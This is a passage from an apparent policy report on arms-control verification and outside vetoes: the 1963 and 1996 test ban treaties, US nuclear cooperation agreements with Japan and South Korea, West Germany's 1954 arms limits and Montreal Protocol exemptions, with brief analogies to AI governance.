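The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them a year. If inspectors chose among 100 tremors at random, a single secret test would have a 3% chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer of three inspections and a 7% chance under the American offer of seven. If the Soviet Union carried out ten secret tests in a year, the chance of inspecting at least one would be 27% with three inspections, 53% with seven and 90% with twenty. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better. The difference between three and seven therefore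 mattered, but neither number could guarantee that a cheat would be caught, and American officials talked of deterrence rather than certainty.

The Americans had also overestimated the problem. In January 1959 they announced that new data made it much harder to tell tests from earthquakes, and Soviet delegates rightly objected. The US Air Force had counted far too many small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

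By early 1963 some officials thought a compromise was near. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the official American record shows that Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Kennedy in March about settling at around five inspections, a number Kennedy was also willing to consider. But Khrushchev believed that the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had hinted at two to four, while Dean told Kennedy he had mentioned only eight to ten. So Khrushchev thought he had already accepted an American offer, and the Americans thought he was refusing to bargain.

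Agreement on the number of inspections might not have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about the size of the area to be searched, the inspectors' nationality, and which tremors would justify a visit. Khrushchev distrusted the whole idea, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy assured him that inspectors would stay under Soviet escort and see less than one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory in any year. But Khrushchev's fear of spying had some basis, since President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

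### The 1963 treaty bans what outsiders can detect

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would not permit any inspections and withdrew his earlier offer to allow some, according to the Office of the Historian. The envoys saw no point in arguing and instead proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions with its own instruments. The three governments agreed on a text in ten days and signed it on 5 August.

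The treaty still allows underground tests, as long as no radioactive debris crosses the border. Kennedy wrote in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that it prohibited only the tests "that we ourselves can police". He had already told Americans in a broadcast, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, that it needed no control posts, on-site inspection or international body. He also promised senators that American laboratories would keep testing underground. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. An AI agreement on this model could cover only data centres that outsiders can detect from a distance.

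The treaty did a lot for public health, because the two biggest testers moved underground. It did little to slow the arms race, and Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. France and China never signed, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The 1963 treaty also gives its three original members a veto over amendments. In 1991 other members held a conference to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States had made clear beforehand that it would block the change.

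### Four ways to detect a test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids nuclear explosions of any size anywhere. It provides for an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, to run a worldwide monitoring network. The treaty is not in force, so a preparatory commission has been building and running the network since 1997. It uses four methods:

- Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, and they are the main means of detecting underground tests.
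- Hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans, where sound travels very far.
- Infrasound stations pick up pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, the only one of these signs that can prove an explosion was nuclear.

The plan provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine tenths of them now work. Each host country owns and runs its stations but sends the data to Vienna. The data centre there filters out events that appear to be natural, but it must still give members all the data, raw and processed, according to the Arms Control Association. The centre leaves each government to decide whether somebody has tested a bomb.

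The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, although the first was smaller than a kiloton. A country can try to hide a test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the vibrations. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued as early as 1958 that decoupling could defeat a test ban. Decoupling is difficult because the tester has to dig the cavity without anyone noticing and keep the radioactive gas from leaking.

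### Thirty votes to send inspectors

Under Article IV of the treaty, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), a member that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection based on data from the network, its own technical intelligence, or both. The organisation's director-general asks the suspected country for an explanation, and the country must reply within 72 hours. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. Without them, preparations stop and the request goes no further.

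A challenge inspection under the CWC goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Suppose 25 of the 51 members voted for an inspection, 10 voted against and 16 abstained. The inspection would fail under the test ban treaty, which requires 30 votes in favor, but would go ahead under the chemical rule, because opponents would need 39 votes to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on a test ban inspection, so if both sit on the council, 20 other members can block it by abstaining.

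Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. It can last 60 days, plus up to 70 more if a majority agrees. Drilling, the surest way to find out what happened underground, also needs a majority vote. The inspected country can protect its secrets through managed access, as under the CWC. The council can punish a frivolous request by making the accuser pay the costs or by suspending its right to request more inspections.

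China did most to get the high threshold. Western governments wanted inspections to go ahead easily, while China feared that the United States would use them to spy on it. The June 1996 draft required a simple majority of 26 votes, and China got this raised to 30 in talks with the United States that August. Some governments also wanted to exclude national intelligence as grounds for a request, because allowing it would give countries with spy satellites an advantage. The United States refused to give way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, and intelligence remained permitted grounds for a request.

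The higher threshold protects countries from harassment, but it also lets a powerful country avoid inspection if it can persuade about 20 council members to abstain. The rule is untested because the treaty has not entered into force.

### A nuclear power offers to ask for permission

The test ban talks also included an unusual offer by China to accept an outside veto. China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as mining. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports in *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) that nearly all other countries objected, because a civilian explosion can also yield military knowledge. Iran proposed that four fifths of the members should have to approve each explosion. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, proposed a strict approval procedure with international monitoring on site.

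China offered to let foreigners rule on its own explosions, probably because the alternative was a complete ban. Other countries still thought the offer too generous to the nuclear powers, which could use it as a reason to keep their bomb designers at work. Under the final text, a conference held ten years after the treaty takes effect may consider whether to allow such explosions. Any single country could block the change, because the conference would have to agree by consensus and the amendment that followed would fail if any member voted against it. China accepted this, which let it say that the question remained open.

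### Why the nuclear powers were ready to sign

By 1996 the five nuclear-weapon states had carried out more than 2,000 tests. The United States had done over 1,000, the Soviet Union 715, and Britain and China 45 each. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China used the last months before the treaty to finish testing. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, despite protests across the Pacific, and China held its last acknowledged test in July 1996.

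Computers were also replacing some of the tests. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advised the American government, concluded in 1995 that the United States could keep its existing weapons reliable without nuclear explosions. President Bill Clinton then backed a complete ban and promised the weapons laboratories about $4.5 billion a year for simulation and experiments. The laboratories could still carry out "subcritical" tests, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. France planned a similar program.

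The third reason was a promise made in return for extending the NPT. When countries without nuclear weapons agreed in May 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, the conference set 1996 as the deadline for a test ban. China tested a bomb a few days later, and France announced new tests the following month. Meanwhile, according to the Acronym Institute, the Pentagon was pressing to keep tests of up to 500 tons legal. The anger over these moves made it harder for the nuclear powers to break the promise. The Acronym Institute reports that during 1995 the United States dropped a clause that would have let it leave after ten years, Britain and France dropped an exception for safety tests, and all three agreed to ban even the smallest explosions.

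None of this required the five nuclear-weapon states to give up weapons. American diplomats interviewed by ADST (2016), an association that collects oral histories, recalled that the five agreed the treaty should not reduce their stockpiles. Britain, France and the United States also refused to list ending the development of new weapons among the treaty's aims. They accepted only a sentence describing limits on that development as a result of the ban.

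India considered this unfair, since a ban would least restrict the countries that had already tested the most. It also wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which it did not get. It blocked the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where no country had a veto. The UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) records 158 votes in favour, three against and five abstentions. Within two years India had tested five devices, and Pakistan began its own tests less than three weeks after India's first.

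### The Senate refuses in 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Republican leaders took no action on it for two years, then agreed at short notice to a quick vote. When it became clear that the treaty would lose, Clinton asked for a delay, and more than 60 senators from both parties signed a letter supporting one. A few conservatives insisted on going ahead with the vote. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, far short of the 67 votes needed.

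The opponents argued above all that nobody could verify the ban. A country could muffle a small test, and the United States would then need 30 votes for an inspection, from a council on which it had no guaranteed seat. They also feared that American weapons would become less reliable without testing. The directors of the weapons laboratories testified that the simulation program was going well, but that it was too early to be sure it could replace testing permanently. Many Republicans also doubted that a treaty would stop a government determined to build a bomb.

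Supporters replied that a test small enough to escape detection would teach a beginner little. An experienced country such as Russia would learn more, they said, but it already had reliable weapons. If the American arsenal ever developed a serious fault, the president could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice. Several former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it, and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany published a joint appeal to the senators.

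Later evidence favoured the supporters on reliability. Since 1999 the US government has certified every year that it does not need to test, and the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that the country had the technical means to keep its weapons reliable. The supporters were also right that larger tests could be detected, but nobody can promise to detect every test with a yield of a few tons or a few hundred tons. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much such tests matter.

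The Senate had approved the CWC only two years earlier, despite similar objections about cheating. But the CWC was about to take effect even without the United States, which would then have lost a seat on its governing council and some trade. The test ban could not take effect without the United States, so rejecting it would not lead to either loss.

### Forty-four countries can each hold it up

The treaty takes effect only after all 44 countries named in an annex have ratified it. Negotiators chose countries that took part in the talks and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted the ban to bind India, Pakistan and Israel. The rule protects each nuclear power from giving up tests while a rival continues, but it also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect.

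Nearly 180 countries have ratified the test ban treaty, but nine of the 44 that must ratify it before it can take effect have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said he wanted to mirror the American position. Russia remains a signatory, still hosts monitoring stations, and promised not to test unless the United States did. The withdrawal had no legal effect because the treaty was not in force, but it removed a political obstacle to Russian tests.

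On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said in an interview that Russia and China were testing secretly. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any such tests, said on 2 November that they would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless asked his officials on 5 November for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

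### The accusation against China in 2026

At the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said it had used decoupling to hide its activities and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the claims "outright lies". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR (*The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*, 2026) that the treaty does not define an explosion, so China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. The American government interprets it as banning them.

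Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which he said was almost certainly an explosion. The station belongs to the network of the CTBTO, whose executive secretary, Robert Floyd, answered that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone. According to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*, he also said both were well below the level of test the network is designed to detect. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the waves were consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from only one station, so he thought a natural event was still possible (*U.S. releases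 new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

Some arithmetic shows why the evidence is so hard to read. Seismologists often estimate the magnitude of an explosion in hard rock as

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

By this formula, an ordinary buried explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 5 tons. In theory, setting off the explosion in a large cavity can weaken the signal about 70 times, in which case the real yield could have been nearly 400 tons. The same small tremor could therefore have come from a natural event, a minor blast or a militarily useful test.

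An on-site inspection could have helped decide between them, but the United States can't request one until the treaty is in force. If it had been in force in 2020, Washington would have had to persuade 30 council members with a faint signal from one station and whatever intelligence it was willing to share. An inspection now would also find less. Argon-37, one of the main gases inspectors look for, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so any trace from June 2020 is long gone and inspectors would have to drill for evidence.

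China says that the United States is inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground, which the Energy Department said would help it detect low-yield nuclear explosions (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The blast imitated a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

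## Vetoes held by allies: nuclear fuel and West German arms

For decades the United States has been able to stop some of its closest allies from using their own nuclear fuel in certain ways. The allies bought American reactors and uranium under agreements that gave the United States this veto. In 1954 West Germany accepted a veto over the weapons it could build, held by countries that included several Germany had occupied ten years earlier.

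### What a nuclear customer must ask permission for

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act forbids American companies to export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has signed a cooperation agreement with the United States. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets nine conditions for these "123 agreements". Three of them amount to a veto, because the customer needs American approval to:

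- reprocess or enrich the material, or otherwise alter plutonium, highly enriched uranium or used fuel;
- transfer material or reactors to another country;
- store separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium at a particular site.

These conditions also cover whatever the American equipment produces. If a country puts Australian uranium into an American reactor, it needs American consent to reprocess the used fuel. The United States can also require a non-nuclear-weapon state to return what it bought if that state tests a bomb or ends its IAEA safeguards.

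The law does not require customers to give up enrichment and reprocessing for good. The United Arab Emirates did so in its 2009 agreement, which a State Department spokesman called "the gold standard". But the Obama administration decided in 2013 not to demand this of every customer, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a guide for the US Congress. In the preamble to its 2014 agreement, Vietnam states only that it intends to buy its fuel on the international market.

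Washington can give its consent case by case. The energy secretary must publish a finding that the step will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", then wait at least 15 days. For reprocessing, the secretary must also send Congress a report and wait 15 days while Congress is in session. If the plant is new, the secretaries of state and energy must judge that it won't significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a theft long before the thief could make a bomb.

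The law promises customers "timely consideration", but they may not proceed without an answer. Japan made the first request under this procedure in August 1978, asking to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. According to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member of Congress wrote to the president with his concerns and announced hearings, and the administration postponed its final decision. Japan eventually got approval.

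The alternative is advance consent, which covers a whole program for many years. India has had advance consent since 2010 for two reprocessing plants, on condition that it build them for the purpose and put them under safeguards. Japan obtained it in 1988 after a long dispute over a single plant.

### Tokai, 1977

By early 1977 Japan had spent more than $200 million on a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, and had nearly finished it. Japan depended heavily on Middle Eastern oil and hoped to use plutonium from the plant in breeder reactors, which can make more fuel than they burn. The State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a briefing paper from November 1980, acknowledges that the American government had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the plant.

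The United States turned against reprocessing after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used reprocessed plutonium. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States and asked other countries to pause as well. Japan's Tokai plant was about to start reprocessing used fuel that had originally come from the United States. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the issue a matter of "life and death" for Japan.

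The United States had a narrower legal claim than section 123 gives it today. A 1968 agreement let Japan reprocess American fuel once the two governments had jointly determined that safeguards would work at the plant. In April 1977 American officials told Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to the Japanese foreign ministry, that they would have "extreme difficulty" making that determination, according to the State Department's *Nonproliferation and Reprocessing in Japan* (1977).

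Washington's real objection was to reprocessing itself. In *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) conceded that American rights under the clause concerned only whether safeguards would be effective, and that forcing Japan to adopt a different process would go "far beyond the intent" of the clause. So Washington was using a condition about inspection as a veto over the plant. An AI agreement that allowed training only where inspectors could do their work could be used the same way.

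That summer American and Japanese experts examined 14 ways of running the plant, looking mainly for one that never produced pure plutonium. The leading candidate was co-processing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium. The experts estimated the costs at between $240 million and $2.2 billion, and found no foolproof method. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out that a country with suitable equipment might separate the mixture within days, according to declassified American papers cited by Costello (2003) in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

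Smith and colleagues gave Carter three options. Japan could run the plant as designed while testing better safeguards. It could start the plant as designed with a limited amount of fuel and switch to co-processing experiments later. Or the United States could require Japan to convert the plant to co-processing before starting it. Smith's group recommended the second option and warned that Japan would probably reject the third as interference, since the United States had neither required co-processing of the Europeans nor done it itself.

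Carter chose the middle course, and the two governments settled in September. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years. In return, it put off a plant for converting the plutonium into reactor fuel, though it had already paid a West German company $5 million towards the plant. It also agreed not to make any major move towards a second, much larger reprocessing plant. If Japan had not accepted co-processing after two years, it would get no more American-origin fuel to reprocess.

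The deadline did not hold. Washington extended the deal and then loosened it.

| Date | What Japan could reprocess at Tokai |
|---|---|
| September 1977 | 99 tonnes over two years |
| 1979–1980 | No additional fuel, but more time, eventually until April 1981 |
| January 1981 | Another 50 tonnes, if Japan took no step towards a new plant before June |
| October 1981 | Up to the plant's full capacity of 210 tonnes a year |
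| July 1988 | Advance consent for 30 years |

In the first four years, Washington allowed Japan to reprocess 149 tonnes, less than the plant was designed to handle in a single year. Breakdowns also reduced output. The January 1981 terms come from a State Department telegram, *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981), written when the 99-tonne limit was about to close the plant.

The veto also had a lasting effect on how the Tokai plant worked. The October 1981 settlement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Joint Determination for Reprocessing of Special Nuclear Material of United States Origin* (1989), provides that Japan will blend the plant's plutonium with uranium soon after separating it. This was less than the Americans had wanted in 1977, because the plant still separated pure plutonium first, but Japan no longer planned to turn it into pure plutonium fuel. American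 pressure also delayed the next plant, but it didn't stop Japan from reprocessing.

### The advance consent of 1988

The 1981 settlement called for a long-term arrangement by the end of 1984. The United States and Japan signed one in November 1987, and it took effect in July 1988. It let Japan reprocess American-origin fuel at agreed plants, send fuel to Europe for reprocessing, and bring the plutonium home, without seeking American approval each time. Congress debated the agreement heatedly but did not block it.

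Before 1988 Japan needed Washington's agreement to reprocess each batch of fuel. Since then, advance consent has let Japan go ahead unless Washington suspends that consent, which the agreement allows only on serious grounds such as a significantly greater risk of proliferation. The United States can still legally refuse, but it now has to act first, and a public move against a major ally would be politically difficult.

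American officials had argued about this since the late 1970s. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy for nonproliferation and the lead author of the 1977 options paper, wanted to replace case-by-case approval for Japan and Western Europe with approvals lasting several years. He feared these allies had come to see the United States as an "unreliable supplier". Mike Mansfield, the ambassador in Tokyo, called the American restrictions a "thorn" in Japan's side that Washington should remove completely. Senator John Glenn opposed making an exception for Japan, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

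Gerald Oplinger, a National Security Council staff member, predicted in 1980 that the plants planned in Japan and Europe would produce far more plutonium than breeder reactors could use. He was largely right about Japan. Its main breeder reactor ran for only 250 days in over 20 years, and by 2017 the country owned about 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, 11 of them stored in Japan, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). By the IAEA's measure, 48 tonnes is enough for about 6,000 bombs.

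In July 2018 Japan promised to reduce the stockpile, reportedly after pressure from the United States and China. The agreement's initial 30-year term ended that month, and either government has since been able to end it by giving notice. That may have given American pressure more weight than it would have had a decade earlier.

### South Korea asks for the same

American influence over South Korea's nuclear program extended to equipment from other countries. In 1975 South Korea agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States had no right of consent over French equipment, but American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger both the loans for its next reactor and the alliance, under which tens of thousands of American troops were stationed in South Korea. South Korea cancelled the order in early 1976.

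The current 123 agreement between the United States and South Korea took effect on 25 November 2015, for 20 years. It replaced one from the 1970s, which the two governments had extended by two years because the talks were so difficult. South Korea wanted advance consent like Japan's. The new agreement neither bans nor allows enrichment and reprocessing outright. It gives South Korea advance consent to examine used fuel and carry out the early stages of pyroprocessing (recycling used fuel in molten salt) at certain laboratories. To enrich American-supplied uranium, even to below 20%, South Korea must first consult Washington through a joint commission and get its written agreement.

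South Korea has two practical arguments for more freedom to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. Its storage pools for used fuel will start to fill up around 2030, and it imports all the enriched uranium for its 26 reactors, about a third of it from Russia. But reprocessing would not solve the storage problem quickly, because a plant would take many years to build and would produce highly radioactive waste of its own.

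The United States moved towards the South Korean position in a joint fact sheet on 14 November 2025, after President Trump met President Lee Jae-myung. It said it supported "the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, in line with the 123 agreement and American law. It also approved South Korean plans to build nuclear-powered submarines. The fact sheet also covered tariffs and South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States, so the nuclear concession was part of a larger bargain.

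The statement did not itself give consent or set any dates or quantities. Submarine fuel needs a separate agreement because the law bars military use under 123 agreements. In September 2026, ten months later, Kerr and Nikitin still listed the 2015 agreement as in force, expiring on 24 November 2035. To reprocess American-origin fuel, South Korea would still need either the findings and report to Congress that the law requires, or a revised agreement, which Congress could also reject.

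Opponents of consent in Washington worry that South Korea might want a bomb. Polls of South Koreans regularly find about 70% in favour of having one, and President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility publicly in 2023. In 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Supporters reply that the country has been under the Additional Protocol since 2004, and that an ally with its own fuel supply would depend less on Russia.

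### West Germany's promise of 1954

The Western allies wanted West German soldiers to help defend against the Soviet Union, but France in particular feared a German army. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan to put German troops into a joint European army. That autumn nine governments met in London and Paris and agreed that West Germany would have its own army inside NATO and accept limits on the weapons its factories could make.

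Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on West German territory. He also accepted a list of conventional weapons that West Germany would not make, including long-range missiles, strategic bombers, warships of more than 3,000 tons and submarines of more than 350 tons. The promises became part of the treaty of the Western European Union (WEU), whose members were West Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. No member could leave the treaty for 50 years.

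Only the conventional limits came with a procedure for changing them. A limit stayed in place unless NATO's supreme commander in Europe, always an American, recommended the change, West Germany requested it, and the WEU's Council approved it by a two-thirds majority. That took five of the seven votes, so France needed two other members to block a change. Lifting the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons would have required a new agreement.

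West Germany received a great deal in return. The occupation ended in May 1955, and West Germany joined NATO, whose members promised to treat an attack on it as an attack on themselves. It could raise an army of up to half a million. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most WEU members except in an overseas emergency. Britain therefore also accepted a limited outside veto, and in 1957 it sought the Council's approval before cutting its forces.

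The Council relaxed the conventional limits about ten times. In 1958 it allowed West Germany to make anti-tank missiles. In 1961 it allowed destroyers of up to 6,000 tons, and by 1973 it had raised the submarine limit in steps to 1,800 tons. It dropped all limits on warships in 1980 and the remaining conventional limits, on missiles and bombers, in 1984. Requests needed the supreme commander's support, which kept those NATO did not want from reaching a vote.

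The ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons outlasted the WEU, which closed in 2011. The united Germany renewed it in a 1990 treaty with the four wartime allies. But the original wording left some room, because Adenauer had promised only not to make the weapons on German territory. In 1957 and 1958 the French, West German and Italian defence ministers secretly discussed making nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and ended the talks. From the late 1950s West German aircraft also trained to deliver American nuclear bombs, which stayed under American guard.

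### Why the veto weakens

A supplier's veto is strongest when the customer has no other supplier, as when the West depended on American uranium enrichment. Japan's April 1977 proposal to settle the Tokai dispute included an extra three years' supply of enriched uranium and American help in developing Japan's own enrichment. American controls on AI chip exports rely on a similar dependence.

But customers who fear refusal have reason to look for other suppliers. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enrichment because its plants were fully booked. European governments were already building their own plants, and the Soviet Union was selling enrichment to Western Europe. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978 then required the United States to renegotiate existing agreements on stricter terms, which made American supply look less dependable.

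India shows how far a veto can weaken. The 1978 law cut off American fuel for India's Tarapur power station because India did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants. France took over the supply in 1982, so India kept the station running without meeting the American condition, and the United States lost most of its influence over the plant.

In 1980, American officials disagreed about how much influence the United States still had over nuclear trade. Smith wrote that it was "increasingly limited". Oplinger replied that the United States still had a veto over more than half the used fuel that new French and British plants could reprocess, and nearly all the fuel for the planned Japanese plant. He thought that firm refusals could make the plants much less attractive as investments. Both could be right, because the United States keeps its veto over fuel it has already sold, but using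 the veto drives away future buyers.

Even in 1977 the American veto did not cover used fuel from the British-supplied power reactor at Tokai. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that this fuel could yield enough plutonium for Japan's next breeder reactor. Japan negotiated anyway, which suggests that it cared about more than this plutonium. It wanted to use the plant it had paid for, and it relied on the United States for its defence.

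Dependence on an ally for defense lasts longer than dependence on it for nuclear fuel. South Korea can buy uranium from France or Russia, but neither would defend it against the North. The cancelled French reprocessing plant shows that an ally can use its protection to veto a project even when it has no legal right to do so as a supplier. But the ally may be reluctant to threaten to abandon South Korea, because the threat could persuade South Korea to build its own bomb, the outcome it was meant to prevent.

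West Germany's limits on conventional weapons ended for a different reason. Its allies now wanted West German ships and missiles on their side, and they no longer feared its army. West Germany still depended on NATO as much in 1980 as in 1955, and no other protector was available. The allies never lifted the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons, because it still served their interests.

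### The complaint of unequal treatment

Japan complained in 1977, correctly, that Washington was treating it worse than Western Europe. The American agreement with Euratom gave the United States no right to refuse reprocessing in member states, so West Germany, unlike Japan, could reprocess fuel without American consent. The 1978 law required a new agreement that included a right of consent, but Euratom did not accept one until 1996, and that agreement gave American consent in advance. In the meantime, American presidents granted annual waivers so that fuel exports could continue.

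South Korea now makes the same complaint about Japan. Both are industrial democracies, American allies and members of the NPT in good standing, but only Japan may reprocess its fuel. The WEU's rules were unequal too. Only West Germany had promised not to make the forbidden weapons. The rules also let the Council limit, by majority vote, the nuclear stocks France kept on the continent once France began producing nuclear weapons, but France never let the Council apply this rule.

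Smith answered for American officials in 1980 that nonproliferation policy had always discriminated between countries, and that the only alternatives were to export nothing or to treat "Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany". On this view, the supplier judges the customer's record and neighbourhood along with its treaty status. South Korea's secret experiments count against it, as does its 1992 declaration with North Korea, in which both gave up enrichment and reprocessing plants. Allowing the South to enrich or reprocess would make it harder to hold the North to that promise, though the North has long since broken it.

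When the Tokai plant became an issue, Washington had no serious evidence that Japan was less trustworthy than West Germany. An old agreement happened to give the United States a veto over Japan's reprocessing but not West Germany's. Japan also had a finished plant by 1977, so it could argue that a refusal would destroy an existing investment, whereas South Korea had cancelled its plant before construction began.

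Japan also did not object to unequal rules in themselves. In April 1977 Imai proposed a secret understanding that would have reserved plutonium technology for the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. The American officials replied that they could not make such a "frankly discriminatory" statement, and that allowing reprocessing abroad would be awkward because Carter had just halted it at home.

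A supplier that makes an exception for one state risks giving others an argument for the same treatment. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing, but its agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States offers a neighbour better ones. Saudi Arabia wants to be free to enrich. Some observers think the Trump administration is reconsidering its demand that Saudi Arabia give up enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. If Saudi Arabia is allowed to enrich, the Emirates could ask for the same right.

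## The Montreal Protocol: asking other states for exemptions

Japan and South Korea had to ask Washington for permission because they depended on American uranium or American protection. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, the United States had to ask other countries for permission. From 2005, American farmers could get newly made methyl bromide, a pesticide, only if the treaty's other members agreed.

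Ozone, a gas found mostly 10 to 25 miles above the ground, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s scientists found that some manufactured chemicals destroy it, most importantly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. As the ozone layer thins, more people get skin cancer and cataracts. The United States and 24 other countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it now has 198 members.

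### Banned unless the members agree

The Protocol limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume, and most of the limits eventually fall to zero. "Consumption" means production plus imports minus exports, so a country can keep using stocks it already has. The American armed forces, for example, don't need foreign consent to use their reserve of halons, which put out fires in aircraft and tanks.

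Growers inject methyl bromide into the soil to kill pests before planting. The limit for industrial countries became zero on 1 January 2005, except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production for uses they agree are critical. Without an exemption, an industrial country may not make or import any, and the other parties can block an exemption by withholding their agreement.

In 1997 the members agreed on what counts as a critical use of methyl bromide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006) lists the criteria. A lack of the chemical would have to significantly disrupt the market, and users must have no technically and economically feasible alternative. A country must also take all feasible steps to use less, and may allow new production only if existing stocks fall short.

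The members had already granted similar exemptions for CFCs, mainly for asthma inhalers. In the late 1990s the United States also got permission to make methyl chloroform, a banned solvent, for the motors of the Space Shuttle and the Air Force's Titan rockets. This is a rare case of a military power asking other governments to approve a material for a strategic program. But the United States asked for only a few dozen tonnes a year, and nobody stood to gain much by refusing.

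### Tighter limits without ratification

The Protocol's negotiators expected the science to change, so they made it easier to tighten an existing limit than to add a new chemical. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The latest, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, covers HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate but don't harm ozone. In November 2026, 22 members had not ratified it, according to AllAfrica's *Rwanda*. Members can cut a listed chemical faster by "adjusting" its schedule. An adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to approve it.

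Members must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they can't, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrial countries that vote. The 1987 text instead required the two thirds to account for at least half of world consumption, which gave the biggest users much more weight. There are now about 50 industrial members, so about 25 of them could block a change, but the United States could not do so alone. A country that loses the vote is bound by the result unless it leaves the treaty, which takes a year's notice.

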